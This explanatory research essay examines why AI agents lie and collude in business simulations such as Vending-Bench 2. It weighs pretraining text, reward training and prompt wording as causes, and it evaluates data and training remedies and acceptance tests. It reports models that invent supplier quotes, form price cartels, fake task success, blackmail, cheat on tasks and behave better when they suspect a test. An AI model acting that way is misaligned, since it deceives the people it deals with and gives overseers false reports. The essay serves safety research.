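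Another example is less convincing. The source article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the model trained with text feedback wrote 80. This counts as disinformation, but the model may have rounded or miscopied the number. Populist rhetoric isn't necessarily deceitful either. The experiment is good evidence that rewards can increase false claims without any change to the corpus, at least in Qwen's social media posts. It is weaker evidence that rewards make a model lie habitually, since more than 97% of both models' pitches passed the check before and after training.

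### Instructions to do whatever it takes

A model that lies after being told to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance may simply be obeying. If so, models given this instruction should behave alike and become more honest when the wording changes.

Andon Labs' simulation instructs every model to pursue the same aim, yet GPT-6 Astra never lied and GPT-6 Sol did. The instruction alone is therefore not enough to produce lying, although some models might not lie without it.

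The pretraining and instruction explanations can overlap, because a model learns from its corpus what people tend to do after hearing a phrase like "do whatever it takes to hit the target." A shop manager whose boss says this might work late or might forge an invoice. In a corpus, the phrase could come before a sports team's extra training or before a gangster's threats. In the persona mixture formula, the phrase would increase the weight of ruthless characters if they often appeared after it in the model's training data.

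Misconduct can also occur without an instruction to break rules. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes Harvard Business School research in which AI agents ran a simulated vending machine business for a year with the aim of maximising profit. The agents showed a "broad pattern" of misconduct, including lying, concealment and collusion, although nobody had told them to cut legal corners. But an order to maximise profit still puts pressure on a model, so this doesn't show what the agents would have done if their owner had asked them to run the business well.

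Anthropic varied the instructions more directly in a test of how Claude models use a computer. The researchers made the intended solution to ordinary tasks impossible, for example by asking the model to tag a GitHub issue (an entry in a software project's list of problems) that did not exist. The honest response is to tell the user, but an overeager model might create the missing issue, tag it and report success. Some system prompts encouraged this kind of behavior and others discouraged it. Opus 4.8 misbehaved less than all earlier Claude models under every prompt, and discouraging prompts reduced its rate further. So both the prompt's wording and the model's training affect behavior, as Kutasov and colleagues also found with their "ruthless" prompt.

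An instruction to be honest may not keep a model honest once training has rewarded it for dishonesty. El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, but most kinds of misconduct increased during training. The instruction may still have helped, since models without it might have misbehaved more.

No published test appears to have changed the "whatever it takes" wording in Vending-Bench 2 while keeping everything else the same. Three versions of the prompt would be enough for a first attempt:

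- the existing wording
- a request to run a profitable business
- the existing wording plus a ban on false statements to suppliers, customers and rivals

If the second version nearly eliminated the lies, the original wording would be the main trigger. If the model kept lying under the third, the lying would be a habit that an explicit instruction can't override. According to Andon Labs, a year of simulated business costs $104 in usage fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, so running both models six times with each of the three versions would cost about $10,400.

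The ban may make a model think that someone will read its emails. To check for this, we could also tell the model in half of the runs that nobody will review the correspondence. If the model lied again in those runs, the ban would have worked mainly by making it expect scrutiny.

### Whether lying in a simulation is fair play

Bankrupting a friend at Monopoly doesn't show that a person likes bankrupting people. By this argument, a model that knows its suppliers are computer programs has no reason to be honest with them. Fable 5 reasoned this way when it considered keeping a refund on the grounds that the customers were only part of the simulation.

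The analogy with games is imperfect. Poker players have agreed to be bluffed, but the Vending-Bench prompt describes a business and contains no statement that deceit is allowed. The simulated supplier hasn't agreed to be deceived, though it can't lose any money. A model could reasonably treat the lie as harmless without treating it as permitted by the task.

Fable 5's refusal to commit insurance fraud is a stronger objection. Andon Labs points out that the model refused acts that seem milder than some it was willing to carry out. The insurer and the supplier were both imaginary, so if Fable 5 lied only because it believed nobody was real, it should have been willing to commit the fraud too. Awareness of the simulation may still have been part of the reason, since a model might use it to excuse minor offences while its training still keeps it from committing well-known crimes.

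TechFeed reports another reply from Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, who rejects the idea that a model is safe as long as it knows it is in a simulation. Nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from a real business, the way people can tell a video game from real life. A model that lies whenever it believes it is in a simulation will lie to a real supplier if it mistakes a real business for a simulated one, and the two don't look very different when the business is run by email.

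Competition matters as well as awareness. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, but that misconduct was more pronounced in the Arena, where they competed, than when a model ran its business alone. The rivals and suppliers were equally simulated, so awareness can't easily explain this. The difference may mostly reflect opportunity, since a model without rivals has nobody to fix prices with.

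Knowing that it is in a simulation doesn't always make a model bolder. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled the research paper behind it, including that each product has a price sensitivity and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model assumed that the testers had arranged it. It treated customer complaints as exam questions and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It traded timidly, ordering too little to get wholesale prices and bargaining weakly, and finished twelfth. Timid trading isn't necessarily honest, but the result counts against the idea that a model becomes ruthless once it knows nothing is real.

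*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by peralice, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, tested whether two Claude models cheat less when told they are being evaluated. The task offered a tempting way to cheat, and some copies began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

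These findings make more sense if we distinguish a model's belief that nobody will be hurt, which gives it a reason to lie, from its belief that someone is assessing its conduct, which gives it a reason to be honest. The line that peralice added encourages the second belief. The Vending-Bench prompt, which tells the model that only its balance counts, encourages the first if the model realises that it is in a simulation. Asking only whether the model "knows it is a test" would not separate the two.

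This also makes good conduct harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across peralice's set of traps, but it also lied about its solutions in ways that were hard to spot, and it exploited flaws in a programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. Opus 4.8 is also good at recognising tests. When the UK government's AI Security Institute showed it records of real use and artificial copies of the same tasks, it told them apart with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. A model that stays honest for a year in a vending simulation might therefore be doing so only because it expects someone to check.

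Developers can measure whether a model believes it is being tested, but that is useful here only if they also measure how the belief changes its conduct. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's tools linked such a belief to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that these percentages don't show whether the belief made the model behave better or worse. Claude's constitution asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it is being tested, and says it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". By that standard, a model shouldn't lie to a supplier even if it knows the supplier is simulated.

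Anthropic researchers suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representation of being evaluated and found only modest changes in behaviour. Doing the same to a model that lies in Vending-Bench would directly test the simulation explanation. If Opus 5.5 invented just as many quotes with this representation suppressed, its lies would need another explanation. The suppression would have to target both the belief that the suppliers are fictional and the belief that someone is grading the model, since the two may have opposite effects.

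Outside researchers can't do this with a closed model, and telling the model that the suppliers are real may not work if its training data included the benchmark's paper. They could instead have the model buy stock for an actual shop. A person would read every email before it was sent, count the false statements and hold back any email that contained one.

### Two diagnoses from the same company

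Anthropic's researchers mainly blamed Claude 4's blackmail on the pretraining prior, while the company blamed Opus 4.7's business dishonesty partly on later training. These explanations don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and situations. Few developers would train a model on hundreds of exercises in which it discovers an engineer's affair, so in that situation it has to rely on what it learned from text. But a company might well have a model practise bargaining with suppliers thousands of times.

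Both causes can also contribute to the same lie. Reward training can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already, because the scoring rule has nothing to reward until the model tries it. Pretraining can supply the first attempts. The method that El and Zou used, in which two attempts compete and the model learns from the winner, makes this easy to calculate. Let q be the share of attempts that contain a lie, and w the probability that a lying attempt beats an honest one. Both attempts lie with probability q², and exactly one lies with probability 2q(1 − q). If the model learns to imitate the winners exactly, the share after one round is

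new q = q² + 2q(1 − q)w = q + q(1 − q)(2w − 1)

If lying gives no advantage, w is 0.5 and the share stays the same. The share grows if lies usually win and shrinks if suppliers catch most of them. If q is zero, it remains zero whatever the reward.

Suppose lies win 70% of the time. The next table shows the share of attempts in which the model lies for two invented corpora. With one corpus, the model lies in 2% of its first attempts, and with the other, it lies in 0.2%.

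| Corpus | No reward training | Ten rounds of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| More examples of successful lying | 2% | 41% |
| Fewer examples of successful lying | 0.2% | 5.6% |

In this example, removing the rewards would reduce the lying rate from 41% by 39 points, and switching to the other corpus would reduce it by 35. These reductions add up to more than 41 points because the rewards multiply the tendency to lie that the corpus supplies, so no fixed percentage of the lying can be attributed to pretraining. Anthropic could therefore be right that removing business training made Claude more honest, even if that training had amplified a tactic from the corpus.

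The example also shows how a cleaner corpus could give false reassurance. The model that starts at 0.2% catches up with the other after only seven extra rounds. Unless the cleaner corpus eliminates the tactic completely, enough rounds of bad rewards will bring it back. Changing w is more reliable, because a scoring rule that makes lies lose would reduce lying from either starting point.

None of this requires text that admires liars. A fraud-prevention guide explains how invented quotes work, and a model trained on it could try the trick. Admiration would matter if it made the first attempts more common, or if it made the model more likely to keep lying when the reward was small. To test this, researchers could run the experiment with approving and condemning narrators, then give every copy of the model the same reward training. On this account, reward training could turn a small difference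 between the copies into a large one.

Real reward training is more complicated than this formula. It may reward a whole year's balance rather than a single email, and the model may learn a general policy from a few successes. A model can also try, by chance, a tactic that no text describes, so the tactic's starting rate is unlikely to be exactly zero.

### Comparing laboratories whose corpora are secret

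Comparing models from different companies doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining text, because the models differ in many other ways. If Claude lies and GPT doesn't, the cause could be more ruthless-winner text in Anthropic's corpus or any of those other differences. The corpora are also secret. Anthropic describes the training data for Opus 4.8 only as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

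The web portions of these corpora probably overlap heavily, since companies collect pages from the same public internet. The open corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared were also very similar in their political positions. But corpora that are mostly alike can still differ in the parts that most influence a model. One company might license a large library of business memoirs, or generate negotiation stories and use them near the end of training, when Tice and colleagues found that relatively little text can have a large effect.

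If two models did share a corpus, that corpus alone could not explain why only one of them lies. Opus 5 joined price cartels and Opus 5.5 rejected them, for instance, probably because Anthropic changed the post-training. But the shared text could still be necessary for the lying. Suppose two models learn the false-quote trick from the same memoirs, and one developer later penalises it. Only the other model still lies, but it might not have lied without the memoirs.

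GPT-6 Astra's pretraining corpus almost certainly contained some praise for ruthless people, yet the model made the most money without lying. So such text doesn't make lying unavoidable, even under a prompt that demands profit at any cost. We can't tell whether OpenAI's training suppressed a tendency to lie or the tendency was never strong.

Similarities between different companies' models are also hard to interpret. Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol all invented quotes from rival suppliers, which could point to a common source in human writing, but the trick is obvious and the simulation rewards it. Researchers could test whether models depend on familiar tricks by making an unusual lie profitable, for instance with a supplier that gives discounts to buyers whose storerooms face north. A model that invents a north-facing storeroom as readily as a rival quote is using whatever lie is profitable,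 whereas one that invents only the quote is more likely to be repeating something it has read or practised.

Open models allow a better comparison because researchers can follow one model through its training. They could give each saved copy of Olmo 3 the real offers and the opening of the same email to a coffee supplier, then count how often it continues with a false quote. They could then train the finished assistant on short purchasing tasks, once with a score based only on price and once with a penalty for lying. If false quotes were already common in the base model's emails, pretraining would be a likely source. If they became common only after the price-based training, the scoring rule would be the more important cause, although the base model might have supplied the first few.

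## Changing the training data and checking that it worked

If an experiment shows that text about ruthless winners does make models lie more in business, a developer could delete the text, label it, rewrite it or add other text to counter it. The developer could also leave the corpus alone and change the later training. The evidence for these remedies comes from work on other kinds of text, namely toxic language, harmful requests and documents about AI.

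The table estimates how much text each remedy would change in a corpus of 550 billion tokens. It assumes the invented classifier from the section on measurement, which flags 0.4% of documents, half of them wrongly.

| Remedy | Change to the corpus |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes 2.2 billion tokens, half of them by mistake |
| Labelling | Keeps every document and adds markers to the flagged ones |
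| Rewriting | Replaces up to 2.2 billion tokens |
| Comments in the assistant's voice | Adds about 0.2 billion tokens |
| New stories | Adds perhaps 0.5 billion tokens |

### Filtering

To filter a corpus, a developer scores every document with a classifier, deletes those above a threshold and replaces them with others. This takes much less compute than pretraining, and developers already do it for other kinds of text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexually explicit or similar content, but none of these filters would remove a politely written memoir about ruining a competitor.

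A filter for text that admires ruthless winners would make most of its mistakes on documents that only resemble such text. A historian may describe a railway baron's bribery in admiring detail before condemning it. A court judgment sets out a fraud step by step, a newspaper quotes the swindler's boasts, and a consumer warning explains why invented quotes work. A model needs these documents to recognise when someone is cheating it, and gullibility has already proved expensive for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has experimented with filtering out information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the aim there was to remove the knowledge itself, whereas a purchasing agent should know how invented quotes work and still not use them.

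Training on some unpleasant text may even make a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from zero to 25%, and trained two models on each mixture. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

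| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After every kind of correction it was less toxic than the clean model, although only slightly when the correction was training on example answers. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. But weak steering of the 4chan model gave a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the clean one and harmed text prediction much less.

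Li and colleagues explain this by how neatly a model separates one concept from others. If each concept has a direction in the model's internal activity, they define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1, so the overlap is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the direction for lying about prices has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for persistent bargaining. Pushing the model one unit away from lying would also push it 0.8 units away from persistence, which could produce an honest buyer that accepts the first price. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push would reduce persistence much less. Li and colleagues found that adding examples of a rare feature to the training data of a very small network reduced that feature's entanglement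 with others.

This is a reason to keep some stories about liars, but the evidence doesn't transfer directly. Toxic language is easier to recognise than approval of deceit. 10% of a corpus is also 40 times the invented 0.25% share of ruthless-winner text, and Li and colleagues tested no share between zero and 5%. Removing such a small share might not affect later correction, or it might remove most of the examples from which a model learns to distinguish lying from bargaining.

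Other results for filtering are mixed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested a model that skipped 27.6 billion tokens of text rated as harmful. On moral dilemmas, it ranked learning and creativity as its top values, as the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues had more success, but their filter removed almost everything about AI. An equivalent filter for business would remove almost everything about competition, including the text about honest competitors that makes a ruthless persona less likely in the mixture formula.

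### Labels and rewritten documents

Labelling lets a model learn from a document while marking it as something the assistant shouldn't imitate. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested an early version in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored each sentence for toxicity and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence. To generate text, the researchers started with the "good" marker, so the model continued with the kind of sentence that had followed that marker in training.

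The model trained with markers had only 124 million parameters. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without them. The markers also balanced low toxicity and general ability better than filtering did. Introducing them only during fine-tuning worked much less well.

A single sentence is enough to identify an insult, but a narrator's approval of a lie may become clear only pages later. A developer would therefore have to label whole scenes or documents, and long books would need a labeller that can still access the start of a scene when it reaches the end. Labelling errors would do less harm than filtering errors, because a mislabelled court report stays in the corpus instead of being removed.

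In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used both labels and rewriting to change the training data for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and had a language model rewrite unsafe pages with an explanation of what was wrong. One page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the racism behind it to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then those into educational articles about ethics.

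They also inserted a warning marker throughout unsafe pages. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure looks one token ahead and drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that marker.

The next table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after each model had gone through safety training and then further training on school mathematics.

| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
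|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above, plus ethics articles | 20.0% |
| The above, plus warning markers | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think the model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe material because it had never seen any, though the safest pages also covered fewer subjects. They added the other components one after another, so the table doesn't show how well each would work alone. Adding the markers only during assistant training was much less effective, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

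These results are about refusing harmful requests from other people, but a model that invents a quote does so without being asked. Refusing too much would also hurt a business, because an agent that turns down honest suppliers has nothing to sell. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests. On a different test, however, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that Maini and colleagues' released model refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as the paper's own models did.

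A developer could rewrite only the narrator's judgement in ruthless-winner text, as in the experiments proposed earlier, and keep what the story teaches about fraud. The developer would have to generate up to 2.2 billion tokens, far fewer than the more than 100 billion that Maini and colleagues generated. But the classifier would miss a fifth of the ruthless-winner documents, so their praise of liars would stay in the training data. If the rewritten documents all had the same machine-written style, the model might associate the disapproval with that style rather than with lying.

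### Comments and explanations

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* leaves the original documents unchanged and adds comments in the voice the assistant will later use. The researchers first wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the model. A language model then read each selected document up to a random point and wrote a first-person reaction citing relevant principles. The researchers did this for 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was ordinary, so that the assistant's voice wouldn't appear only next to harmful material. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 2.7 billion tokens to a corpus of 500 billion.

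In a memoir about an invented bid, such a comment might read: "The seller lowered his price because he believed in a bid that didn't exist. I would have shown him my real offer and asked him to beat it."

The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with the comments throughout pretraining, only near its end, or not at all. In dilemmas about AI conduct that the training didn't target, the model with comments throughout chose the risky option about 18 or 19 percentage points less often than the other two. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a fifth of the training text, the advantage was about 2 to 4 points, so a small pilot study could miss the benefit. For resisting jailbreaks, adding the comments near the end worked at least as well as including them throughout.

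This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues, who found that documents added late in training changed their base models more than documents spread over the whole run. The two experiments used different kinds of text and different tests, so neither shows when a developer should introduce material about honest trading.

In the smaller models, comments in the third person did little to improve understanding of the constitution, which suggests that a critic's essay about tycoons would be a weak substitute. Training on the comments but not on the documents around them was also ineffective on that measure. This is further evidence against deleting the original text.

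The comments improved choices in the dilemmas only if the post-training examples were written in a matching style. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* calls this persona binding, meaning that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character that pretraining created. To check whether values came from pretraining, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain principles. The assistant still cited the missing principles 21% as often as usual, while a model trained without the comments never did.

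A developer who has already finished pretraining can add explanations in midtraining instead. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) uses documents about a model's specification, the developer's statement of how the model should behave. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, these include internal memos, research reports and blog posts. The researchers think a model learns from examples of good behaviour what to do but not why, so it fails in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic says the method improves how models generalise from later alignment training. A memo written for this purpose could explain to a purchasing agent that suppliers use reported quotes to set prices for other customers, so a false quote harms people outside the deal.

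OpenAI got a less encouraging result when it added documents to a larger model's training data. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the documents about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason by rewarding them on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, without any safety training.

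On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On more realistic tests of chat and independent work, the first two copies usually behaved about equally well. On the chat tests, both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents, even though one of them had been trained on documents about AI systems doing wrong. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may draw the model's attention to alignment. If so, stories about crooked traders could have the same effect on a reasoning model as stories about honest ones.

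Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their added documents survived reward training, but they used different documents and rewarded harmless behaviour. Relying on added text therefore seems unwise unless the later rewards also favour honesty.

### Writing stories in which honest competitors win

Kutasov and colleagues published their procedure for producing large, varied sets of documents. A language model first lists about a hundred types of document, then divides them into several thousand subtypes. It drafts several documents for each subtype in one session, which helps it avoid repeating itself. A fresh copy of the model then reviews and rewrites each draft. The researchers instruct the model to avoid names that models overuse, such as Sarah and Chen, and to use a range of tones, including ones critical of the constitution.

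The review can matter a lot. For a related set of conversations where the assistant advises users on ethical dilemmas, skipping the final rewrite of the answers raised the rate of misconduct from about 1% to 19%.

A good business story has to show the honest character being clever as well as decent. For example, Ilse buys floor tiles for a builder, and a rival tells the factory that her firm is almost bankrupt. When the factory demands cash in advance, she asks what has changed, guesses where the rumour came from and sends a letter from her bank. She considers inventing an offer from another factory but decides against it, because the manager would plan his production around a buyer who doesn't exist. Instead she offers to collect the tiles on Tuesdays, when his loading bay is idle, and gets a better price than her rival.

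Ilse notices the deceit early so that most of the story shows how someone deals with a liar rather than how the liar works. She wins by offering something the factory values, because the model would learn little about competing honestly if the police simply arrested her rival. She tells the truth because of its effect on the manager, a reason that would still apply if nobody could catch her lying.

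Honest characters should sometimes lose. A model that reads only stories in which honesty succeeds could learn that honesty is a way to win, and give it up when lying would work better. In some stories Ilse should tell the truth, lose the tiles and not regret it. The crooked rival should also be polite and competent, because a cartoon villain wouldn't help a model recognise a well-written fraudulent email. Some of the traders should be AI systems, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents about AI had more effect on an assistant. Nobody has tested these choices for business stories.

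Adding advice conversations might take less data. Kutasov and colleagues needed 3 million tokens of them to match the improvement from 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to their tests. In a business version, a purchasing clerk could ask whether to mention a quote that doesn't exist, and the assistant could explain how to press for a discount without inventing one.

### Inoculation prompting

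The remaining remedy is to leave some bad examples in later training and change the instruction that comes before them. During training, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) adds a short instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model is in use.

In the simplest experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, with the answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples had no added instruction, the model learned to use both Spanish and capitals. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost always answered in English but still often used capitals.

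Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The surprise of an answer, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it. Suppose a model would normally write a particular false quote with 1% probability, a surprise of 6.6 bits. If an instruction to invent quotes raises that probability to 60%, the surprise falls to 0.7 bits. The model can then fit the example mostly by following the instruction, without learning to lie in other contexts.

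A developer might use this method on negotiation transcripts that teach useful bargaining skills but contain invented price quotes that are hard to find and remove. The wording of the instruction would matter. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misconduct caused by training on insecure code and two other narrow datasets, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. By analogy, a general instruction like this could stop a purchasing agent from praising dictators while it went on lying to suppliers. An instruction that describes the invented quotes would be a better choice.

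The unwanted behaviour can also return when a prompt resembles the training examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for poisoned fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they moved the complaint "Hey I feel bored" from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

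The same pattern appeared with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary prompts. When told to answer in a code template, it gave them 22.3% of the time even with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. A further 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour did not completely remove the problem either.

Inoculated models had this weakness too. The original instruction could bring back the misconduct, but so could harmless instructions with a similar form, and even instructions that meant the opposite. For example, a model inoculated with "You invent competing offers" might lie after reading "You never invent competing offers". The effect was smaller but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning.

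These findings also make an earlier result less reassuring. Betley and colleagues had found little broad misconduct in models trained on insecure code for a security course. Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same kind of training and found broad misconduct when the test prompts also mentioned education. An acceptable context in the training text may confine bad behaviour to similar contexts rather than remove it.

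*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour if it produces internal activity similar to what the inoculation instruction produces. This similarity predicted the effect better than measures based only on the text. Developers with access to a model's internals could measure it to find risky business prompts before release.

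O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to make the boundary clearer by inventing a marker with no previous meaning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave when the marker is present but behave well otherwise. They then trained it on risky advice with the marker in every prompt. Without the marker, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. On broader tests, misconduct fell from 41% to 17%.

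Ordinary inoculation prompting still prevented risky advice better and did about as well on the broader tests. The benefits didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to those used in training brought back some misconduct without the marker. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the method isn't ready for developers to depend on.

### Whether models return to their pretraining

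A developer may remove a bad habit and then see it return after a customer fine-tunes the model for a new job. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites Ji and colleagues (2025) as part of the evidence that later training can erode good behaviour. One explanation is that the model reverts to tendencies it learned in pretraining.

Further training can make a model comply with many more harmful requests, even when the new training data is harmless. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, the ordinary model complied with almost no harmful requests after safety training, but with 38.8% of them after further training on school mathematics. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested its models before and after training on 60,000 chemistry examples, and compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model.

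This may mean only that the models forgot their most recent training, not that they reverted to their pretraining. If they had reverted, the models trained on moral comments throughout pretraining should have kept refusing harmful requests, but they stopped refusing too. The models' choices in moral dilemmas fit reversion better, because all the models got worse but those trained on comments from the start remained the best. Models may forget refusals easily but keep values from pretraining for longer.

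Mixing a small set of the original safety examples into later training is a partial remedy. When the researchers added 3,000 of them to the chemistry training, compliance with harmful requests stayed at about 2% and the models mostly kept their values. A company that fine-tunes a purchasing agent on its own product catalogue could likewise include a few thousand examples of honest negotiation. Nobody has shown that this would be enough if the new training also rewarded lying. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* lists whether the effects of its own method survive reward training as an open problem.

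### An acceptance test

Whichever remedy developers choose, they need to test the finished model on scenarios unlike any the remedy used. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to their tests lowered the rate of misconduct in those tests, but not on measures they had kept separate. The test should therefore use unfamiliar trades, such as leasing farm machinery or bidding for freight, and unfamiliar tricks, as in the story experiment.

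The test should also include prompts that resemble the material the developer tried to neutralise, such as an opening in the style of a tycoon's memoir, an order to do whatever it takes, or the inoculation instruction and its opposite. Otherwise it might miss the sort of hidden misconduct that Dubiński and colleagues found.

After all post-training, developers should run the test on both the finished model and a comparison model that is identical except for the remedy, because OpenAI's experiment shows that an effect visible in midtraining can disappear later. A customer who fine-tunes the model should run the test again.

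The number of runs depends on the size of the improvement the developer wants to detect. Suppose the comparison model forms a cartel in a third of its runs, as Opus 4.8 did in Andon Labs' tests, and the developer hopes to reduce this to 20%. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of runs per model, and p₁ and p₂ are the two cartel rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With rates of 1/3 and 1/5:

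n = 7.85 × (0.222 + 0.160) / 0.0178 ≈ 170

Comparing the two models takes about 340 runs in total. Fisher's exact test is a little stricter and needs about 185 runs per model. With the 12 runs per model that Andon Labs had, the chance of detecting this improvement would be about one in ten. Detecting a much larger fall, from a third to 5%, would take about 30 runs per model.

Simulating 340 years would cost about $35,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $162,000 with Opus 5.5, at the prices Andon Labs gives for a model running a business alone. Cartel tests would cost more because they need several competing models. Shorter simulations would make these tests affordable, as long as the simulations still gave competitors enough time to approach one another.

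These runs would compare only two trained models. As in the story experiment, judging a method requires several copies trained with it and several trained without it. If the cartel rates of identically trained copies have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, spreading the runs over five copies raises the number needed from 170 to about 195 per method.

A result of zero lies also has a margin of error. If a model tells no lies in 170 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs with a lie is about 3/170, or 1.8%. At that rate, a company running the model in 1,000 shops would see lies in about 18 of them over a similar period.

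The test must then check that the model can still bargain, and the price it pays honest suppliers is a good measure of this. The developer should decide in advance how much extra cost is acceptable and test whether the increase is smaller than that, because a small test can produce a result of "no significant difference" even when the model has lost a lot of skill. If the limit is 5% and prices vary between negotiations with a standard deviation of 15%, a one-sided 5% test needs about 110 negotiations per model to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally skilled model is within the limit.

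A test of resistance to fraud needs to measure both how often the model pays fraudulent suppliers and how often it turns away genuine ones. A model that rejected every supplier would never be defrauded, but it would be useless as a buyer. Some fraudulent suppliers in the test should sound honest and some genuine ones should write badly, so that the model has to check their claims rather than judge their tone.

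When a model must pass every part, a good model can easily fail. If four independent parts each have 80% power, a remedy that meets all four targets will pass every part only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Increasing the power of each part to 95% raises this to 81%, but the cartel comparison would then need about 280 runs per model.

Finally, the developer has to check that the remedy hasn't just made the model better at spotting tests. OpenAI raises this possibility for documents about AI behaviour, and it could also apply to stories about honest traders if their plots resemble the test. Anthropic has developed a measure of how easily someone can tell a test transcript from real use, which could help developers find and fix unrealistic suppliers in the test. Developers could also randomly vary the signs of a test, for instance by using obviously invented company names in half of the runs.

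If honesty improves only in the runs that look like tests, the remedy has failed. Detecting a difference of 13 percentage points between the improvement in those runs and the improvement in the others takes roughly 1,360 runs, about four times the 340 needed to detect the improvement alone. Short email negotiations are the practical choice for that many runs, but they can't replace the long simulations, in which a model has months to form cartels and find out whether anyone punishes them.
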